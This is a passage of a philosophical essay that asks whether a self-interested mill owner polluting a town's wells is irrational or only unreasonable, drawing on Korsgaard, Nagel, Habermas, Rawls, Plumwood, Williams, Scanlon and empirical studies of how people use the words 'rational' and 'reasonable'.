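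3. The people downstream can suffer and have plans too.
4. So the harm that bad water would do them also gives reasons.
5. These are reasons for anyone who can affect the water, including people who will never drink it.
6. So the mill owner has a reason to keep his dye out of the wells.

Korsgaard supports step 2 by asking why his ends matter to him. If he wants a new loom, it is worth having only because he has chosen to make cloth, so he treats his choices as able to make things worth having. She thinks his choices can do this only because he is a rational being who sets himself ends. A woman downstream who plans to open a bakery is also a rational being who sets herself ends.

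A consistent egoist can accept everything up to step 4 but deny step 5. He agrees that the townspeople's illness gives them a reason to avoid the water, and even to sue him. His principle is that each person has reason to look after himself, and he applies it equally to everyone. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen without having any reason to help him.

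Nagel defends step 5 by asking the egoist how he would like it if someone did the same to him. Most people would resent it as well as dislike it, and to resent what someone does is to think that he had a reason not to do it. This is a good argument against most callous people, who complain when others treat them as they treat others. But the mill owner wouldn't resent a rival who behaved as he does. If a rival upstream poisoned his well, he would dig another and hire a better lawyer, but he wouldn't think the rival had a reason not to do it.

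Nagel also compares other people with one's own future. Someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it now. If she saw no such reason, she would be treating her future as less real than her present. Nagel thinks that the egoist similarly treats other people as less real than himself. The egoist can answer that other people are real but are not him, whereas the traveller will still be the same person when she is in Rome.

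Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* that this answer raises a problem. If a reason can count for one person and not for another, someone may ask why it can't count at one time and not at another. Asking why I should care about a stranger's illness sounds rather like asking why I should care today about my own illness in thirty years. An egoist who thinks that everyone must look after his own future has to reject the second question while insisting on the first. The mill owner can avoid the problem by saying that his old age gives him reasons only because he cares about it now, but he then holds a desire-based theory and is no longer an egoist. On that theory, his illness gives him a reason that the town's illness doesn't because he minds only his own.

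Nagel later claimed less. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he says that everyone has a reason to want his bad headache to stop, but not everyone has a reason to want him to climb Kilimanjaro, however badly he wants to. This is more believable, and it would still protect the wells, since illness from bad water is much more like a headache than like a failed climb. But it relies on the thought that pain is bad whoever has it. An egoist who rejects that thought may be wrong, as Parfit thinks the man who ignores agony on Tuesdays is wrong, but he isn't contradicting himself.

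Korsgaard defends step 5 differently. She borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that nobody could have a language only he could understand, and argues that reasons are public in the way words are. If you are tormenting a stranger and she calls on you to stop, Korsgaard argues that you can't hear her words as mere noise and must either stop or find some answer. This fairly describes how most people react, but one can understand another person's reason without sharing it, as the mill owner does when he reads the town's petition, understands every word, and takes it to his lawyer.

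In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard extends her argument to animals. People value themselves partly as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and fish are such creatures too. If step 5 is sound, the mill owner has a reason to spare the fish, apart from any reason to spare the people. Rivers and species have no point of view, so this argument would protect them only for the sake of the animals and people that depend on them.

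### Working on people and reasoning with them

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would say that the mill owner treats the petition strategically. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) distinguishes strategic from communicative action. In strategic action, a person aims at success and treats other people's decisions as conditions to predict and influence. In communicative action, people look for an agreement that each can accept for reasons, and they make their plans depend on reaching it. Both the kidnapper in Bratman's mafia case and a person who flatters a customer act strategically.

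Habermas illustrates communicative action with a professor who asks a student to fetch him a glass of water. If the professor is making a request rather than a threat, the student can challenge it in three ways. He can say that the nearest tap is too far away, that the professor has no right to treat him as a servant, or that the professor really wants to embarrass him in front of the seminar. These challenges concern the truth of what the professor assumes, the rightness of his asking, and his sincerity. Someone who speaks in this way undertakes to answer such challenges. Habermas calls the ability to offer and criticise such claims communicative rationality.

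The mill owner's school roof would not meet these conditions. It works because the parents take it for generosity, and would stop working if he announced that he was paying them not to sue. Habermas argues that such concealed strategic action is parasitic on honest communication, because a liar can succeed only where people mostly expect the truth. That seems right, but it doesn't make the liar irrational, just as a forger can be very clear-headed even though he depends on there being real banknotes.

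Habermas also makes a more ambitious argument, which starts from the claim that anyone who seriously argues for something assumes that those affected may speak, that nobody may force them to agree, and that the better argument should win. If the mill owner told a public meeting that the town's interests didn't count, he would be denying something he assumed when he chose to argue with the people there. Habermas tries to derive from such assumptions the principle that a rule is valid only if everyone affected could accept its consequences.

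One could object that these are rules for discussions, and that a man might let everybody speak and still go home and open the sluice, or might stay away from the meeting. In a 1983 essay, Habermas considered a sceptic who refuses to argue, and replied that nobody can withdraw from this kind of talk altogether without damaging his own mind. That may be true of a man who never reasons openly with anyone, but the mill owner reasons openly with his lawyer every week and withdraws only from the people downstream. He never justifies himself to the people he harms. Habermas has described something valuable that the mill owner fails to do, but it doesn't follow that the mill owner contradicts himself.

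### The rational and the reasonable

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls separates the rational from the reasonable. Rational people judge and deliberate well in pursuing their own ends, which need not be selfish. Besides finding means, they weigh their ends against each other and fit them into a plan of life. Reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others will. They also accept that sincere people can disagree about hard questions without either side being stupid or wicked. Rawls didn't try to show that planners who are indifferent to other people contradict themselves.

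Suppose the mill owner offers the town £5 for the permanent right to pollute its wells, knowing that the town has run out of money for lawyers. Most English speakers would understand someone who called the offer perfectly rational, given the owner's bargaining position, but outrageously unreasonable. Rawls takes this way of talking seriously. He thinks that people who are only rational lack a moral sensibility, the desire to cooperate fairly for its own sake, and he remarks that they are close to psychopathic if they want only their own benefit.

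Rawls also denies that anyone can derive the reasonable from the rational, and cites Gauthier's theory as an attempt to do so. In Gauthier's model, a good liar does better than honest people, which suggests that Rawls is right.

Rawls's distinction therefore partly supports the mill owner's defender. The mill owner is rational in Rawls's sense because he judges well how to get what he wants. But Rawls also counts being reasonable as part of practical reason, so he would reject the defender's full claim if "practical rationality" covers all of practical reason. The distinction is enough for a critic who only wants to say what is missing from the mill owner's thinking.

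The mill owner can still ask why he should be reasonable, and Rawls gives him little answer. The book is about how reasonable people who disagree over religion and philosophy can live together, so Rawls assumes they already want fair terms. This kind of fairness also applies only between people who can propose terms and keep them, so it leaves out the fish.

### How ordinary speakers use the two words

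Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, tested whether ordinary speakers distinguish the rational from the reasonable, as Rawls does. In one study, 239 online workers wrote three words for people who behave rationally and three for people who behave reasonably. They tended to describe rational people as logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair. But they also called both kinds of people thoughtful, calm and intelligent, and often used each word to describe the other kind of person.

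The researchers then looked at more than five billion words of online news. They took the 100 nouns that most often followed "rational" and the 100 that most often followed "reasonable", and had coders classify them. Nouns about individuals or abstractions mostly went with "rational", as in "rational self". Nouns that depend on circumstances or other people mostly went with "reasonable", as in "reasonable precaution". The researchers found similar patterns in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

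Other participants considered simple games played for money or raffle tickets. In the dictator game, one player has $10 and decides how much of it to give an anonymous stranger, who must accept the amount. In one experiment, 1,116 people recalled a time when someone acted rationally or reasonably, and then played it. In another, 387 people predicted what a rational person and a reasonable person would do in a prisoner's dilemma.

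| | Rational | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Following nouns about individuals or abstractions | 33% | 6% |
| Following nouns about circumstances or other people | 4% | 40% |
| Average gift after recalling such an action | $3.96 | $4.28 |
| Gave nothing after recalling such an action | 14% | 10% |
| Participants who expected such a person to cheat | 51% | 22% |

The same 387 people expected a rational person to take 12% more than a reasonable one from a common pool. They also tended to want a rational person to act for them and a reasonable person to act for the other side. Another 291 people made the same choice for negotiations, legal disputes and business decisions. The mill owner would have too, having hired the best lawyer in the county while hoping that the town will be understanding.

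These people distinguished being reasonable from being kind. They thought a player who cooperated, was cheated, and then cheated in return was reasonable but not kind. This fits Rawls's idea that reasonable people keep to fair terms as long as others do.

Most participants were North American, so Grossmann and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with about 600 people in Pakistan. Street merchants and villagers who lived mainly by barter expected a reasonable person to give away clearly more than a rational person would. The difference was smaller among bank staff in the city and narrowly missed statistical significance.

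These results suggest that many people would call the mill owner rational but unreasonable. That is a problem for critics who appeal to ordinary usage, as Fogal and Worsnip do in the case of the flat-earther. People may apply "irrational" to a wide range of beliefs and still use a different word for ignoring other people's interests. But participants in these studies did not judge anyone who poisoned wells, and keeping $6 of a $10 windfall is much milder selfishness. The distinction between rational and reasonable is also blurred, since about half of the participants expected a rational person to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if everyone called the mill owner rational, we would learn only what the word means, not whether he has a reason to stop.

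### Reason that destroys what it depends on

Rawls and Habermas have little to say about the fish because fish can't bargain or argue. The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood thought that leaving nature out was a failure of reason. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Environmental Culture*, a review of her 2002 book of that name, says she traced the ecological crisis to a picture of reason as separate from nature and superior to it. People who hold this picture overlook how much they depend on the natural world, and so destroy what keeps them alive. Australian Book Review's *Environmental Culture* describes rationalism as "profoundly irrational, as well as immoral".

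The two halves of that phrase need separate arguments. The charge of irrationality is at least partly about prudence:

1. Nobody can reason, or pursue any end at all, without food, water and a tolerable climate.
2. People who think of nature as a mere background to human life leave this dependence out of their plans.
3. If a whole culture plans like this, it will eventually ruin the natural systems that it needs.
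4. So its way of reasoning defeats its own ends.

An instrumentalist can accept all of this. The disregard is self-defeating on the scale of a civilisation, and may well be the most serious case of its kind. Plumwood gives examples of expertise making matters worse, such as fisheries science that contributed to overfishing and irrigation that filled farmland with salt.

But a culture can defeat its own ends while its members achieve theirs, as the two dyers on the lake show. Plumwood herself says that privileged elites can stay remote from the ecological consequences of their decisions. If so, they have little prudential reason to change, because the damage falls on other people. People can also depend on nature in general without depending on a particular river or species. The mill owner needs clean water but gets it upstream, and Clark's owner can kill every whale and live on the interest.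 The mill owner also doesn't overlook any facts about ecology.

According to its publisher, Routledge, Plumwood's book also argues that we need to see nature as an end in itself and not as an instrument for getting what we want. This claim covers cases that prudence can't, such as that of the last man on Earth. He will soon be dead, so he has nothing to fear from a ruined forest, but if the forest matters in itself, he may still have a reason to leave it standing.

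In defending this claim, Plumwood recommends starting with respect for all living things. Many environmental philosophers instead start with people and extend moral concern to whatever resembles them closely enough. Plumwood objects that this keeps human beings as the measure of everything else. She still thinks people may sometimes use other creatures. She points to indigenous cultures in which people hunt and eat animals respectfully, and argues that a creature can be food and still belong to the moral community.

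She also recommends approaching other creatures as if they might have something to communicate. This is sensible advice about enquiry, because someone who assumes from the start that animals have no minds won't notice evidence that they do, and his low opinion of them will be badly supported. The mill owner gave the fish no weight without ever watching one, so he may be open to this criticism. He could answer it by studying fish, but he might learn that they feel pain and recognise one another and still give them no weight.

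On Plumwood's own account, the mill owner might not count as rational. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her as describing rationality as a form of life, with "balance, harmony, and reconcilability" among a creature's identities, abilities and ends, given the kind of being it is. The reviewer takes this to require socially and ecologically healthy decisions and care about flourishing. But harmony among a man's own ends is close to coherence, which the mill owner has. If a rational person must also care about the flourishing of other living things, the mill owner does fall short, but only because Plumwood has included that care in her definition of rationality. She faces the same difficulty as Aristotle, who couldn't give a bad man an independent test of whether his starting point was false.

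### Cruel but not irrational

Bernard Williams thought that philosophers who look for such a test are making a mistake about what reasons are. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1979) discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. All Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army for the family's honour. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family said that there is a reason for him to enlist, and didn't take it back on learning that nothing he cares about gives him one, they would be claiming that he has an external reason.

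Williams argues against such claims as follows:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could act on it, and it would then help to explain why he enlisted.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what he does intentionally. So Owen would first have to believe that the family's honour gives him a reason, and this belief would have to move him.
3. A stirring speech might produce the belief, but that isn't enough. The claim has to be that Owen would come to be moved if he deliberated correctly.
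4. Deliberation starts from motivations that a person already has. If it could lead Owen from them to enlisting, he would have an internal reason. If it couldn't, there is no way for him to reach the new motivation rationally, and the family's claim is false.

This leaves people with more reasons than one might expect. Williams counts loyalties, emotional habits and personal projects among a person's motivations, and says many of them aren't selfish. He also counts using one's imagination as deliberation, so a mill owner who had never pictured a sick child might have had a reason to stop without knowing it. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, describes the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea, developed from a suggestion of Williams's, that telling a man he has a reason can help to make it true. If he wants the speaker's respect, learning what she expects of him may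 give him a motive he lacked.

The mill owner has already imagined the patients as vividly as he can, and he wants the town's respect only as protection against lawsuits. Williams would conclude that he has no reason to spare the wells. Williams would let us call the man cruel or selfish, but he says it is "bluff" to call such a man irrational once we stop claiming that the man has an internal reason. At the end of his essay, Williams asks whether a person with only selfish motivations is irrational not to pursue unselfish ends. He answers "Not necessarily", though he allows for special cases, and adds that "the trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality".

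The weakest step is the last one. Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that a follower of Kant can agree that reasons must be able to motivate a rational person, but add that anyone who deliberates correctly comes to care about other people, whatever they cared about before. Whether that is true depends on arguments like hers and Nagel's, and Williams can't assume that they fail. John McDowell objected in 1995 that someone might come to see a reason correctly through something more like a conversion than a chain of reasoning. Williams himself says that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought and conversion. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, considers the argument perplexingly weak as it is usually interpreted, and suggests that the usual interpretations are all mistaken.

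Williams's view also has an awkward consequence for a person's own good. Suppose a man needs medicine but has no interest in his health, and neither false beliefs nor poor deliberation explains this. Williams says the man has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine, but he adds that we seldom know this about anyone and usually suspect that the man wants to be well at some level. Readers who agreed with Parfit that everyone has a reason to avoid agony will find Williams's conclusion hard to accept. If they reject it, they can't use his general argument to excuse the mill owner, though they could still hold that only a man's own good gives him reasons that don't depend on what he cares about.

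The story of Owen Wingrave counts against the mill owner's critics in one respect. Owen's family also felt certain that he had a reason to enlist, and anyone can tell another person that they have a reason to do something. The critics have to explain why illness gives the mill owner a reason when family honour gives Owen none. They can say that illness is bad for the people who have it, whereas a long line of soldiers in the family is a poor reason for anyone to enlist. That is a good answer, but it is a claim about what matters, and they have to defend it directly.

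Queloz thinks Williams wasn't offering people a test for deciding what to do. Someone who helps a stranger because every human being deserves consideration doesn't first check whether she wants to help. She sees a reason, although Williams, describing her from the outside, would say it is her reason because of what she cares about. On this reading, the people downstream aren't confused when they say their wells matter whatever the mill owner wants. Williams is explaining why that thought doesn't move the mill owner, without telling them to withdraw it.

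### Scanlon's reply

In a later essay, *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams imagines telling a man that he has a reason to be nicer to his wife. The man asks what the reason is, is told that she is his wife, and replies that he doesn't care. Williams is willing to call the man brutal or selfish, but denies that he must be overlooking a reason.

T. M. Scanlon answered in an appendix to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that calling this man inconsiderate or cruel seems to mean that certain facts, such as his wife's unhappiness, don't move him as they should. That is a deficiency in how the man responds to considerations, and Scanlon can't see how it could be one unless those considerations were reasons for him. Anyone who accepts the charge of cruelty has therefore accepted that the man has a reason to be kinder. Mason (2006), in *Aretaic Appraisal and Practical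 Reasons*, defends a similar view about vices in general. When we call someone unjust or deceitful, we are partly judging how well he guides his conduct by the reasons that bear on it.

Williams could reply that a thing can be deficient without overlooking a reason. A guard dog that is friendly to burglars is a bad guard dog, but nobody thinks it has misjudged what it ought to do. Likewise, a cruel man may lack something the rest of us want people to have.

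The comparison fits a man who can't think about reasons at all, but the mill owner has thought for a month and concluded that other people's wells give him no reason to stop dumping. His critics think this judgement is false. It would be strange for a woman with a sick child to call him cruel for continuing and then agree that her child's illness gave him no reason to stop. Scanlon's reply is therefore persuasive about what people commit themselves to when they call the mill owner cruel, but it gives him no new argument, since he can reject the word along with the reason.

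The two philosophers agree that the mill owner isn't irrational in Scanlon's narrow sense of the word, but they disagree about whether he has missed a reason. If Scanlon is right that he has, the mill owner falls short of substantive rationality.

Scanlon's reply works less well for harm to fish than for harm to people. Most people would readily call a man cruel for letting children drink poison to save money, and the criticism Scanlon needs depends on words like that. Some would call the last man arrogant or destructive, and they could argue in the same way that living things gave him a reason to spare them. But many people who eat fish would hesitate to call the mill owner cruel for killing some, so a critic can't assume they already agree that he has a reason to spare the river.
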